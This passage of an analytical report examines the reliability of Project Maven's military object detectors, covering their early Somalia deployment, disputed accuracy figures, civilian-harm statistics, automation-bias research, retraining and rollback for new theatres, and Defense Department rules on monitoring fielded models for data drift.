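Any analyst would notice 38 extra false detections. When misses double, recall falls from 60% to 20%, but the analyst comes across only one or two more missed vehicles than before, which could easily be chance.

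Some false detections are also much easier to recognise than others. The best-known early mistakes were absurd, such as Maven labelling clouds as flying school buses. When a model labels a blurred truck ten pixels long as a tank, an analyst may never realise that the label is wrong, and the error makes a less memorable story. Anecdotes about a detector's failures are therefore poor evidence of which failures are most common.

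### Maven's first deployment in Somalia

Maven's first users noticed its problems almost immediately. The armed services had been slow to cooperate with the project, so the team turned to people it already knew. According to Manson's interview with Hendrix, one team member had a relationship with a commander in Somalia, and the first models went to American special operators at the Baledogle airbase there in December 2017. The team also chose Somalia partly because a failure there would attract less attention. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration work, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. This made it easier to try an unfinished system, but probably also meant that fewer people outside the unit were watching for mistakes.

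The software was difficult to install because it had to run on older computer systems with strict security requirements, before the military had widespread cloud computing. Once it was running, the boxes it drew around detected objects flickered. The detector examined each frame of video separately, so it might find a person in one frame, lose them in the next and find them again. A detector that finds a person in 90% of frames would score 90% recall in a frame-by-frame test, but in video running at 30 frames a second, an operator would see the box disappear from about three frames every second.

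The models also marked far too many things. The operators found the software useless and disconnected it. Manson writes, in a line quoted by Kraus, that it "may as well have been in a closet". The operators were experienced, were already watching the same video and could do their job without the detector, so they could easily see its faults and stop using it. But once they had disconnected it, they would no longer notice whether it improved.

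The Maven team then sent a contractor who understood drone video analysis. The contractor worked alongside the analysts, in effect as free labour, and persuaded them to try the models again. Together they adjusted how the software displayed its detections. One question was whether to mark a person with an outlined box or a solid blob, which might prevent the operator from seeing whether the person was carrying a weapon on their shoulder.

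Manson told Hendrix that even the person whose job was to promote Maven had thought it would never work. Some sceptics on the project began to change their minds after a live American raid in which an algorithm marked somebody hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

One success is weak evidence of how often the models found hidden people. If the algorithm had also missed this person, the case might not have been reported, and nobody knows how many others it missed. Even so, the detection shows why a unit might tolerate a very unreliable detector, since a box can prompt an analyst to look closely at a place.

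The models still needed that checking. Kraus reports that Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time, despite the success in the bushes. Manson says the technology remained "extremely shonky for years after that".

### Did the models reach 80% accuracy?

Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), published while the deployment was still new, gave a much rosier account. It reported that computers correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days, and around 80% just over a week into the trial, after several software updates. The models were processing video from ScanEagle, a small drone, for intelligence analysts at US Special Operations Command.

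This may well be the same deployment as the one in Somalia, but the details don't match perfectly:

| | Government Executive | Breaking Defense, May 2018 | Manson's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2017 | In use since December 2017 | December 2017 |
| Place | An undisclosed location in the Middle East | Africa Command | Somalia, and also Iraq and Syria |
| Early updates | Six in about eight days | About six in five days | Not reported |
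| Training video | From the Middle East | Not reported | From Somalia |

The second column comes from Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Big AI Program, Maven, Already Hunts Data in Middle East, Africa* (2018), which quotes Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, an officer on the project. His description of the first days in Africa closely matches the earlier account, so the two probably refer to the same trial. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw Maven, also gave details in 2017 that are consistent with Somalia. The new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and animals missing from some of the training videos. The video came from the Middle East and reportedly differed from the region where the team deployed, which suggests that the team was working outside the Middle East.

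The 2017 article, however, places the trial in the Middle East, and Manson's reporting, as Shabibi summarises it, has Maven arriving in Iraq and Syria in the same month. Officials could have given a vague or misleading location to protect the operation, or the article could describe a separate trial in Iraq. The trial was probably in Somalia, but no public source settles the matter. Sources also disagree about the training video. If the models had learned from Somali video, as Shabibi writes, new terrain would be a weaker explanation for their poor start there.

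The two accounts could both be true even if they describe the same deployment. Suppose a video contains 100 real objects. The detector marks all of them and classifies 80 correctly, so it identifies objects correctly 80% of the time. It also draws 100 boxes around bushes and rocks. Only 80 of its 200 detections are correct, so 60% are wrong. A general could truthfully report the 80% success rate while an operator complained that 60% of detections were wrong.

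The 80% figure also came from the people building the system, a week into its use, and the article doesn't explain who did the scoring or on how many images. Shanahan and Floyd both described analysts correcting the models, and Floyd mentioned an on-screen button labelled "Train AI". Analysts can only correct the errors they notice, so their corrections would include plenty of false boxes and wrong labels but few missed people. The developers could therefore see the score improve while the models kept missing people.

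Manson's book also gives lower figures. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's reporting, the first generation of Maven models had detection accuracy below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. The Intercept does not say that these figures apply to Somalia.

### What strikes in Somalia can reveal

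Operators in Somalia could also have learned from the results of strikes, but American records of those results were limited. The Intercept (2019) obtained a document showing that Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and considered two of them credible. The document and comments from a former special operations commander suggested that the command might be counting every man of military age killed in an airstrike as a combatant. If so, it would have recorded a farmer mistaken for a fighter as a fighter, and operators could not have found the mistake in its records.

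Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a database kept by the group that monitors civilian harm, estimates that American actions since 2007 have killed 91 to 167 civilians, while the US military has confirmed five. Airwars relies largely on local reports, which can be wrong, but the military's own records would give reliable feedback only if the military were right about nearly every disputed case.

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of civilian harm before and after Maven's arrival in Somalia. The design was simple. It compared alleged American strikes in the two years up to December 2017 with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, to which the last two rows add a calculation:

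| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Deaths expected at the earlier rate per strike | 25 | 60 |

The minimum estimate of civilian deaths more than tripled, but the larger number of strikes accounts for roughly two-thirds of the 54 additional deaths. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period.

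The remaining third reflects more deaths per strike. This could be a real change, but the numbers are small, and a single strike that killed ten people would noticeably change either average. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by perhaps six or seven percentage points. The 95% margin of error on that difference, calculated with the same formula as for Maven's success rates, is about 11 points, so chance could explain the rise.

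Other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, and his administration loosened a rule requiring near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command gained the power to approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The campaign was already speeding up. Long War Journal reported on 15 November 2017 that the month was already the busiest of the air campaign in Somalia.

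The Intercept's article acknowledges these other factors and says that significant conclusions about AI's role are nearly impossible to draw, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The special operators also disconnected Maven for some time after it arrived, so some of the strikes counted as "after Maven" probably took place without it.

The analysis is stronger as a reply to the claim that Maven made strikes safer. If Maven had greatly reduced civilian harm, deaths per strike would probably have fallen, but the recorded rate rose. The looser rules could have hidden an improvement, so Shabibi is right to write only that there is no evidence of one.

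The analysis cannot show whether data drift occurred, because civilian deaths do not measure the detector's accuracy. A very accurate detector could increase deaths by finding more targets for a commander who accepts more risk, while an inaccurate one that nobody used would have no effect. Even a comparison of strikes with and without Maven would not separate the detector's performance from the decisions people made.

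One example is the strike that killed two people during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, after Maven detected their vehicle. Most American surveillance was watching his compound, and human observers had missed the vehicle. Maven's detection was much like the one in the bushes, which people on the project remember as a success. The Pentagon later opened a second review of the strike and never released the results.

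Better records would make strikes more useful for detecting drift. In principle, a platform like the Maven Smart System could help. Some people told Manson that it improves accountability because it tags every piece of data. An investigator could then trace a strike back to the original detection and its confidence score. It is doubtful that this happens in practice. According to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, a repost of a March 2026 article from The Independent, the United States may not be recording its use of AI in individual strikes. When Airwars asked whether AI had caused an error in a strike in February 2024, a military spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found no indication of its use at any point, but the reliability of that answer depends on the records.

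### Speed, volume and habit

The operators in Somalia could be sceptical because they were examining only a few video feeds and already had a way of working without Maven. Users in a large war have far more detections to review and may no longer have another way to do the job.

One officer described to Manson how he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kraus cites this as a sign that people are taking a smaller role in targeting. The officer wasn't necessarily careless, since a tank in an open field takes a second to recognise and he may have been looking at a series of easy cases. But an outsider cannot tell careful agreement from habit, and the officer may not be able to either.

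Habitual acceptance would also make analysts' decisions less useful for detecting a failing model. Suppose a detector's precision falls from 95% to 70%. If analysts judge each detection properly, the share they reject rises from 5% to about 30%, and anyone reviewing the records can see the change. If they accept everything, the recorded acceptance rate stays at 100%. A developer who treated those acceptances as ground truth would conclude that every detection was correct and might train the next version on the detector's mistakes.

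A unit can test whether analysts notice a model's mistakes by occasionally inserting false detections and counting how many the analysts accept. Airport security similarly adds images of fictional weapons to X-ray scans. The inserted detections need to resemble the mistakes a drifting detector makes, since anyone would reject an obvious error. A supervisor must also remove them before anyone can act on them.

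The volume of targets, as well as habit, affects whether analysts notice a failing model. If 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift checking the targets that the Maven Smart System produces, they would have 14,400 minutes in total. That is about 14 minutes per target at the 1,000 targets a day reported before the platform included large language models, and less than three at the 5,000 a day reported since. Three minutes may be enough to look at an image again, but probably not to find a second source and resolve a disagreement between the two. Manson warns that the process leading to a commander's decision is now so fast that the ability to cross-check is being lost (GZERO Media, 2026).

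People also take part at fewer points in the decision process. The officers Manson met in 2023 and 2024 counted six such points. She told Hendrix that, with the Maven Smart System, computers were replacing people at three of them and a person was becoming a supervisor at another. Each replacement removes someone who might have recognised a bad detection for reasons unrelated to image recognition. An officer choosing a weapon, for example, might know that the supposed missile launcher is in a farmyard he visited last month.

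In their interview, Bateman and Manson touch on whether users who are short of time second-guess the machine first or themselves. If the detector marks a tank under trees where an analyst sees nothing, the analyst has to decide which of them is wrong. Deferring to the detector is sensible if it has usually been right, but after drift the same habit leads the analyst to dismiss a correct observation.

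### Experiments with identification aids

Psychologists have studied such choices by giving people an automated aid and controlling how often it makes mistakes. Most volunteers were students or members of the public, so the results are better evidence of general tendencies than of how an experienced image analyst would perform.

*The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post, and decided whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids. When the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, trust and reliance rose again, even when this was not warranted.

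The first result resembles the operators' quick rejection of Maven in Somalia. The second suggests some caution in interpreting the contractor's success in winning them back. The contractor helped adjust the software, which may have made it more useful, but friendly explanations alone could also have increased its use.

Rice (2009), in *Examining Single- and Multiple-Process Theories of Trust in Automation*, had volunteers search aerial photographs for enemy targets with an aid whose reliability and tendency towards false alarms or misses varied. The results supported the view that false alarms mainly make people less willing to believe the aid when it reports a target, while misses make them less willing to relax when it reports nothing. In the field, this added caution after misses can protect a unit only if somebody finds out about them.

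People can be more alert to an automated system's failures when its reliability varies. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked volunteers to do several tasks in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the instruments for faults. The volunteers caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability alternated between high and low, but only 33% when it stayed constant. When monitoring was the only task, volunteers caught failures efficiently in both conditions.

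Users are therefore more likely to miss drift in a detector that has worked steadily for months, especially if they have other work to do. By contrast, Maven gave the operators in Somalia reasons to distrust it from the beginning.

*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) found that volunteers in a simulated battle relied on a friend-or-foe aid more appropriately when they were told how reliable it was. The experimenters could give a correct figure because they controlled the aid. When a detector moves to a new theatre, however, the figure its users have heard usually comes from the old one and could encourage them to trust detections they ought to question.

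Some familiarity with AI doesn't necessarily prevent overreliance. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. People with the least AI experience were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were more likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course might therefore make some users trust a detector more without helping them notice its mistakes.

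### The Minab school strike

Nobody has shown that drift in a detector contributed to the February 2026 strike on the school in Minab. Press reports blame outdated intelligence and overreliance on AI, and Palantir denies that its software was at fault. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Staff reportedly expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated entries, so an entry without a flag would have looked to them like one the software had checked, just as an empty patch of screen looks like ground where the detector has found nothing. A better alarm might have helped them, but not the users who reportedly ignored the alerts they did receive.

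## Retraining, checking and withdrawing a model

When a detector fails in a new place, its developer usually trains it further on images from there. Project Maven had a routine for this by 2018, which Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, then its deputy chief, described in C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018). An analyst who saw the model mark a palm tree as a person could press the "Train AI" button, which saved the frames just before and after the mistake. Staff took the frames out of the theatre and relabelled them, the developer retrained the model, and the team sent it back, all in about a day.

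That speed applied to small corrections of a model already running at a staffed site. Adapting a model to a new theatre takes many more images and more checking. Floyd also doesn't mention any test between retraining and redeployment.

### Collecting and labelling local images

*Point, click, destroy*, The Economist's review of Manson's book, reports that training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. The review appears to be the only public source for that figure, which is best treated as a rough guide. If each of Maven's 1,500 or more algorithms had used its own set of that size, the project would have needed at least 15 million images. Its training set reportedly contains at least 4 million, so many of the algorithms probably shared images.

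A large collection can still contain very few examples of a rare target. If a missile launcher appears in one image out of 5,000, 10,000 random images will include about two launchers. Staff can search for more, but if they use the failing detector, they will mostly find launchers it already recognises. Old recordings don't always help. Manson told The Wire China that the early Maven team gained access to several years of stored video but could not integrate it with current systems.

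The time needed to label images depends on the kind of label. *Synthetic-to-Real Pipeline for Safe Landing Zone Detection* (2026) puts it at about two hours for one drone image when labellers trace every object to the pixel. At that rate, 10,000 images would take ten people a year. Detectors need only boxes, which are much quicker to draw. At one minute an image, the same ten people would finish in about two days.

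Floyd praised airmen who labelled images while they waited for their security clearances, but Manson says volunteers from the armed services were inconsistent, and that some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the imagery. Maven then tried a series of companies, with varying success. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone, and Manson says problems remain.

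To save time, labellers can start from the detector's own boxes and correct them, but this can pass the detector's mistakes on to the next version. Suppose an image set contains 100 vehicles, the old model marks 40 and the labellers add 30 of the other 60. The remaining 30 have no box, so training treats them as background and penalises the new model for detecting them. Labelling at least some of the images from scratch would show how many vehicles the quicker method misses.

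### The 2022 effort for Ukraine

The best-documented case of retraining for a new theatre is the American effort in early 2022, after detection scores collapsed in Ukraine. According to Bateman and Manson, the targeting cell gathered more satellite imagery and asked Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and other suppliers for better algorithms, which they retrained overnight. They trained the models on the long column of Russian tanks trying to reach Kyiv. The column probably made labelling easier, since many enemy vehicles were in one place and there was little doubt about what they were. It would have been less useful for training models to detect tanks hidden in woods or scattered across fields.

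"Overnight" seems to describe one round of retraining, because Manson told The Wire China that the recovery in scores "took time". According to Kraus, the points of interest that the Ukrainians were regularly receiving by May often included a possible target's elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. Ukraine could act on these points more easily once it received HIMARS, American rocket launchers that can fire GPS-guided missiles.

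It is unclear how much retraining contributed to this success, compared with the network repairs and human checking described earlier. York writes that The New York Times was still reporting mixed results for Maven in Ukraine in April 2024. *Point, click, destroy* puts the cost of cloud computing for the flow of points of interest at $1 million a month, but it doesn't separate the cost of retraining from that of running the system day to day.

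Developers now have far more imagery from this war. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* describes Avengers Labs, a Ukrainian platform where vetted companies can train models on combat footage. A system trained on its data analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects about 70% of enemy targets. The 70% figure is recall, and the report gives no false-detection rate. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British companies may use the data, but only inside the protected platform.

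An American labelling company, Enabled Intelligence, has separately added more than 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage to its training library, according to UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage Are Now Training the Next Generation*. These collections would have been a great help when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, but they would be less useful in a war at sea.

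### Generated images and adaptation with few labels

When real images are scarce, a developer can generate synthetic ones. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, tried this for 15 types of military vehicle, with 8 or 24 real training photographs of each. They tuned a separate image generator on the photographs of each type and used it to produce 150 new images. Adding these to the real photographs raised a detector's mean average precision by up to 8.0% when there were 8 photographs per type. Guiding the generator with outlines from 3D models raised it by a further 4.1%, but gave no extra benefit with 24 photographs per type.

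The team used another 150 labelled real photographs, ten per type, to choose the best version of each detector during training. All the real photographs came from the web, and the same vehicles would usually look much smaller in images from a high-altitude drone.

Generated images seem to work better as a supplement to real ones than as a replacement. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes a comparison in which image classifiers trained on a generator's output consistently did worse than classifiers trained on relevant real images from that generator's own training set. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, call this kind of loss the synthetic-to-real gap. It is a form of data drift that the developer introduces.

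Published tests can make the gap between simulated and real images look smaller than it would be in a war. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) makes this criticism of SAMPLE, a public set of paired real and simulated radar images. The makers of SAMPLE used detailed information about the real vehicles to match the simulations to them as closely as possible. An enemy's vehicles may differ much more from the developer's computer models, for example because their crews have added armour.

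A model can also be retrained with fewer or simpler labels from the new area. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, combined generated aerial images with weak labels, which carry less information than a box round every vehicle. Average precision was 4% to 23% higher than for detectors trained only on the original region, and 7% to 40% higher than for methods that adapt a detector without any labels from the new region. If both ranges cover the same tests, at least one of those label-free methods must have made a detector worse.

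With very few labels, changing only a small part of the model can help. Low-rank adaptation keeps the original network fixed and trains a small set of added numbers. *Analyzing the Impact of Low-Rank Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (Talaoubrid, Mokraoui and colleagues, 2025) found that applying it after an initial round of ordinary retraining slightly improved results on aerial images with one or five examples. With more examples, retraining the whole network worked better.

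*On-the-Fly OVD Adaptation with FLAME* (2025) starts with a general detector for aerial images and refines it for a chosen class using a few labels. The refined detector's average precision was about 54% on one public dataset and 53% on another. For some classes the method could not start because the general detector's first search found no relevant candidates. A unit whose detector completely misses a new type of vehicle would have the same problem, and someone would have to find the first examples by hand.

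### Testing on both old and new conditions

Retraining for one theatre can reduce accuracy in another. Training on snow alone changes the same adjustable numbers the network used to recognise trucks in the desert, and without desert images in the new training set, nothing penalises the resulting mistakes. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Suppose that testers measure the recall of three versions of a detector:

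| Version | Recall in desert | Recall in snow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 26% | 53% |
| Retrained on snow only | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Retrained on snow and desert | 79% | 65% | 72% |

The version retrained on snow has a better average than the original, although it misses half the vehicles in the desert. A tester who reported only the average would hide that loss. Including old images in the retraining prevents most of that loss here, but training takes longer and the developer has to keep the old images. A unit that will spend the winter in snow should prefer the version retrained on snow alone, while a command responsible for both regions should prefer the one retrained on old and new images.

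Floyd's solution was to let operators choose among models tailored to different regions. Retraining one model then cannot harm the others, but somebody has to select the right one, and a drone may cross from bare hills into forest during a single flight.

Rare targets make testing as well as training difficult. Suppose the test set contains only 20 missile launchers. The old model finds 12, and the new one finds the same 12 and four more, so recall rises from 60% to 80%. But if two equally good models disagreed on four launchers, there would be a one in eight chance that the same model found all four.

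If there is time, the team can run the new model in the background on live imagery while analysts keep using the old one. People then check a sample of the images on which the two disagree. This shows how the new model behaves in current conditions before anyone depends on it, but it needs extra computing power and won't reveal objects that both models miss. Whoever approves the new version should see the results for each region and important class. The next section covers official requirements for retesting.

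### Sending the new model out

Updating a model is fairly simple when it runs on a central server but harder when it runs on a drone. The US Navy searches for mines with underwater drones that use image recognition, mainly on sonar images. Updates matter because a mine on sand looks different from one among rocks or debris. According to a Bloomberg report carried by gCaptain, deploying a new model used to take six months, partly because crews had to remove the drones from the sea. By 2024 the Navy could send the model remotely when a drone surfaced, and Major Nick Ksiazek, who led the project, said the whole process took less than a week.

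The Navy has spent more on this system each year. The first contracts, shared among five companies, had a ceiling of $7.5 million. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported the next award, $16.5 million to a group led by Domino Data Lab. Stone's *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026) reported that by spring 2026 Domino had a contract worth up to $99.7 million. These sums pay for a platform that also monitors models in the field, so they don't give the price of one update.

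Domino's chief operating officer told Stone that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week instead of a year. The vendor's example was hypothetical, and a week would be enough only if the Navy already had suitable images of Iranian mines.

A drone in the air or on the water may be unable to receive an update. A detector with 100 million adjustable numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 megabytes. Sending it over a link of one megabit per second would take about 27 minutes, and jamming could stop the transfer. Some drones will therefore keep the old model while others have the new one. Each detection needs to be recorded with the version number of the model that made it, or an analyst could mistake a difference between versions for a difference in terrain.

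Delays can also start before a model is ready to send, as happened with the ship detectors for the Pacific drones. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a set of slides prepared for the Pentagon's developmental testers, suggests that if a programme has no procedure for replacing its model, testers should ask to see the model retrained and redeployed during a live test.

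### Returning to the old version

A unit can quickly return to an earlier model after a bad update, which is called rollback, only if it has kept that model ready to run. Along with the model file, it may need to keep the old model's confidence threshold, class list and software for preparing images. The unit should practise the switch before it is needed, because a later software update may have made the old model unusable.

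Rolling back to the previous version works when the new model caused the problem. If the detector is failing because winter has arrived, the previous version will probably fail too.

Keeping a copy of a model doesn't guarantee that anyone can maintain it. After Google's Maven contract ended in 2019, the startup Xnor.ai maintained the algorithms Google had developed. Apple bought the startup in early 2020 and stopped the work. A unit that loses its supplier this way might still be able to run its old models, but to correct new drift it would need another supplier with access to the models and training data.

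### When retraining has to wait

The quickest response to a flood of false detections is to raise the confidence threshold. Maven's early users could already adjust it with a slider, and Floyd said some might want only detections scoring 80% or more, while others might accept 20% to catch things they would otherwise miss. Suppose that a detector in a new area finds 50 of 100 vehicles at a threshold of 0.5 and also makes 75 false detections. Raising the threshold to 0.8 could have either of these results:

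| Threshold | Correct detections | False detections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 75 | 40% | 50% |
| 0.8, if most false detections have low scores | 30 | 10 | 75% | 30% |
| 0.8, if most false detections have high scores | 20 | 60 | 25% | 20% |

In the better case, raising the threshold leaves the analyst with 40 detections to check instead of 125, but removes 20 vehicles from the screen. In the worse case, drift has given huts higher scores than real trucks, and raising the threshold lowers both precision and recall. A small labelled sample would show which case applies. If the main problem is that snow has lowered the scores of real tanks, the unit may need to lower the threshold instead and accept more checking.

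Requiring a second source can work better. Suppose the threshold stays at 0.5 and the unit also checks every detection with radar, which confirms 80% of the real vehicles and 4% of the false detections. That leaves 40 correct detections and 3 false ones, so precision is 93% and recall is 40%. Both figures are better than with the higher threshold, but the radar has to cover all 125 locations, and a moving vehicle may have left before the radar checks its location. Neither method recovers the 50 vehicles the detector missed at the start.

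A unit can also limit the detector to conditions in which testers have measured its performance, such as daylight, bare ground and a certain range of altitudes. The software should then mark any area outside those conditions as unsearched, so that nobody assumes a blank part of the map is empty.

Switching the detector off makes sense when checking its output takes longer than searching without it. An analyst who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than eight hours to reject the roughly 1,000 false detections calculated earlier for 100 square kilometres of Ukraine. But a targeting cell that has replaced most of its analysts with software cannot switch its detector off as easily as the special operators in Somalia did, because it would then have to search far less ground or find more analysts.

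## What Defense Department guidance requires after fielding

The Pentagon has rules on much of this work, including monitoring, retesting and reverting to an earlier version. The most specific are in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024 and comes from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Operational testing is done by an independent agency, with real users in realistic conditions. Developmental testing, which happens while engineers are still designing and building a system, has separate guidance.

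The manual covers AI-enabled systems that the department buys through its acquisition system. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as most image detectors do. The manual probably applies to the Maven Smart System, because that is now an established acquisition programme, or "program of record". Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg gave it that status in March 2026, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

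Seven of the manual's provisions bear on data drift:

| Duty | Who has to act | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an independent test set that includes unfamiliar conditions | Operational test agency and a "trusted agent" | Which conditions, and how many images |
| Include a monitoring plan in the test strategy | The programme | Who runs the plan |
| Set criteria for new tests after fielding | Program manager | What the criteria are |
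| Support the evaluation of changes caused by updates or "model drift" | Operational test agency | How large a change matters |
| Support monitoring of the fielded system | Operational and live fire test organisations | Whether it includes alerts and rollback |
| Enable "timely detection of data drift" | Operational and live fire test organisations | What counts as timely |
| Evaluate whether users notice and react to unexpected behaviour | Operational test agency | What counts as a pass |

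The program manager is the official responsible for buying and maintaining the system. Live fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. All seven duties are mandatory because the manual states them with "must" or "will" and uses "should" and "may" for advice.

### Test images the developer never sees

Developers share one test set with the government's testers, so that both measure the model on the same images. The independent test set must have no images in common with the other sets, and the developers never receive it, so they cannot adjust the model to do well on it.

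The independent set must represent real operations and include both familiar and new kinds of examples. Testing on it shows how well the model performs as conditions change, which ordinary held-back images cannot do. In the landmine test, the American images served as an independent set for detectors trained in Italy.

Testers choose which unfamiliar conditions to include. They have to build the test set around existing scenarios, such as the department's planning scenarios, so it may leave out conditions from a war that nobody planned for. The set may also consist entirely of synthetic images, and a detector that works in simulated snow could still fail in real snow. The guidance mentions enlarging the set over time only in a list of things that testing "may include".

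The program manager must also give testers access to the training data, and the test organisations are to help the manager secure that access in supplier contracts. Without it, the government might have no training images to compare with those from the field.

### Monitoring plans and triggers for new tests

Manual 5000.101 requires every programme's test strategy to include a plan "to identify and address changes to design or environment" that may require more testing. The strategy must also list the measures that will need rechecking during use because of new sensors, new data feeds or a changing threat.

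The program manager must write a maintenance plan with criteria that trigger new operational tests, and reports on performance, after fielding. How useful the criteria are depends heavily on their wording. "Retest if recall falls below 65%" works only if somebody is measuring recall in the field, while "retest before use in a new climate" can be applied before the model is moved. Either would satisfy the manual, but a nearly useless criterion such as "retest if performance becomes unacceptable" probably would too.

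The manager's plan must also address whether it is feasible to collect new data to update the model as missions change, but the manager does not have to set up that collection.

Test agencies must support the evaluation of "any changes" in how well the system works during use. The manual gives deliberate updates and "model drift" as example causes. The wording is broad enough to include a loss of accuracy caused entirely by the weather.

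Test plans must also state when, how and how often developers retrain the model, and identify the tests that follow. These include regression tests, which check that the model can still do what it could before an update. The manual doesn't forbid a one-day retraining cycle like Maven's in 2018, but the test agency would have to name the tests within it. Most of them would have to be automated, and the manual already requires as much test automation as possible.

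### Alerts, rollback and "timely detection"

Test organisations must support the monitoring of a fielded system. The guidance introduces automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system, and "capabilities to revert to prior versions or safer modes" with the words "such as", so it does not require any particular one. A programme without a rollback procedure could therefore argue that it monitored its model in some other way.

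The provision on drift reads, in full, "Enable timely detection of data drift." It does not specify a method. A program manager could try to meet it with a weekly index of image statistics, a test on learned features or a daily audit of detections, but these would not all catch the same failures.

The provision also appears under the heading "Test Execution", so someone who wanted to do less could read it as covering only the images used in a test. That reading is weak because the preceding provision explicitly refers to fielded systems, but this one is only six words long and does not rule it out.

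### Can users tell when the model is failing?

The operational test agency must evaluate users' ability to "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors". It must also evaluate the instructions users receive and how well they can predict and interpret the system's behavior, including when the system leaves its normal performance range.

For a detector, testers could show analysts footage on which they know the model fails and count how many analysts report a problem. Although the manual doesn't specify this, the footage would need to include missed vehicles as well as false detections, because analysts find misses much harder to notice. An agency that used only absurd errors, such as Maven's flying school buses, would probably find that most analysts report them, but would learn little about whether analysts notice less obvious failures.

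A good result may also not last. Analysts are likely to be more alert when they know they are being tested than six months into a deployment, and some who passed will have left the unit by the time the model fails. The manual does not require the agency to repeat the evaluation when the staff changes.

### What the manual leaves out

Manual 5000.101 sets no minimum recall, no level of drift that requires action and no interval between checks. There is a reasonable case for this, because a detector that suggests places to look doesn't need to be nearly as reliable as one that guides a missile. The manual relies on risk assessments to set the scope of testing for each system. But it could have required every programme to choose and record its own numbers.

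The guidance's glossary also doesn't define data drift or model drift. It defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions, which doesn't work for detectors. Its definitions of precision and recall suit detectors, and the guidance lists both among the measures a test strategy should draw on.

The manual excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and "other advanced types of AI" until testing procedures for them mature. In the Maven Smart System, the manual would cover the detector that marks a truck, but not a language model that helps turn the detection into a target. Image recognition itself would fall outside the manual if a developer replaced a conventional detector with a generative model that describes pictures in words.

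The manual also assigns no duties to the people who use the detector in the field. It does not require a commander to tell the program manager before moving a detector to a new theatre, or to stop using one that is failing.

The manual has one paragraph on how these requirements fit the department's procedures for buying systems, and that paragraph mostly refers to other documents. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, raise the wider question of whether those procedures can keep pace with changing data and models.

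### Guidebooks, frameworks and the toolkit

For developmental testing, the main document is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025). It offers nonbinding guidance to government test teams and is presented as the testing community's current consensus.

The guidebook explains more fully than the manual why one round of testing is not enough. Small changes in an image can change a model's output, the output depends on the training data in complicated ways, and developers keep changing the system, so testers struggle to generalise from any particular test. The guidebook therefore treats testing as a continuum that starts before a formal programme exists and continues with "continuous validation" of systems in the field. It covers in detail how to prepare data and assess a model, which the manual mostly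 leaves to the testers. It also describes runtime assurance, in which a simpler, trusted component can take over from a complex one that misbehaves. This is one way to build the "safer modes" that the manual mentions.

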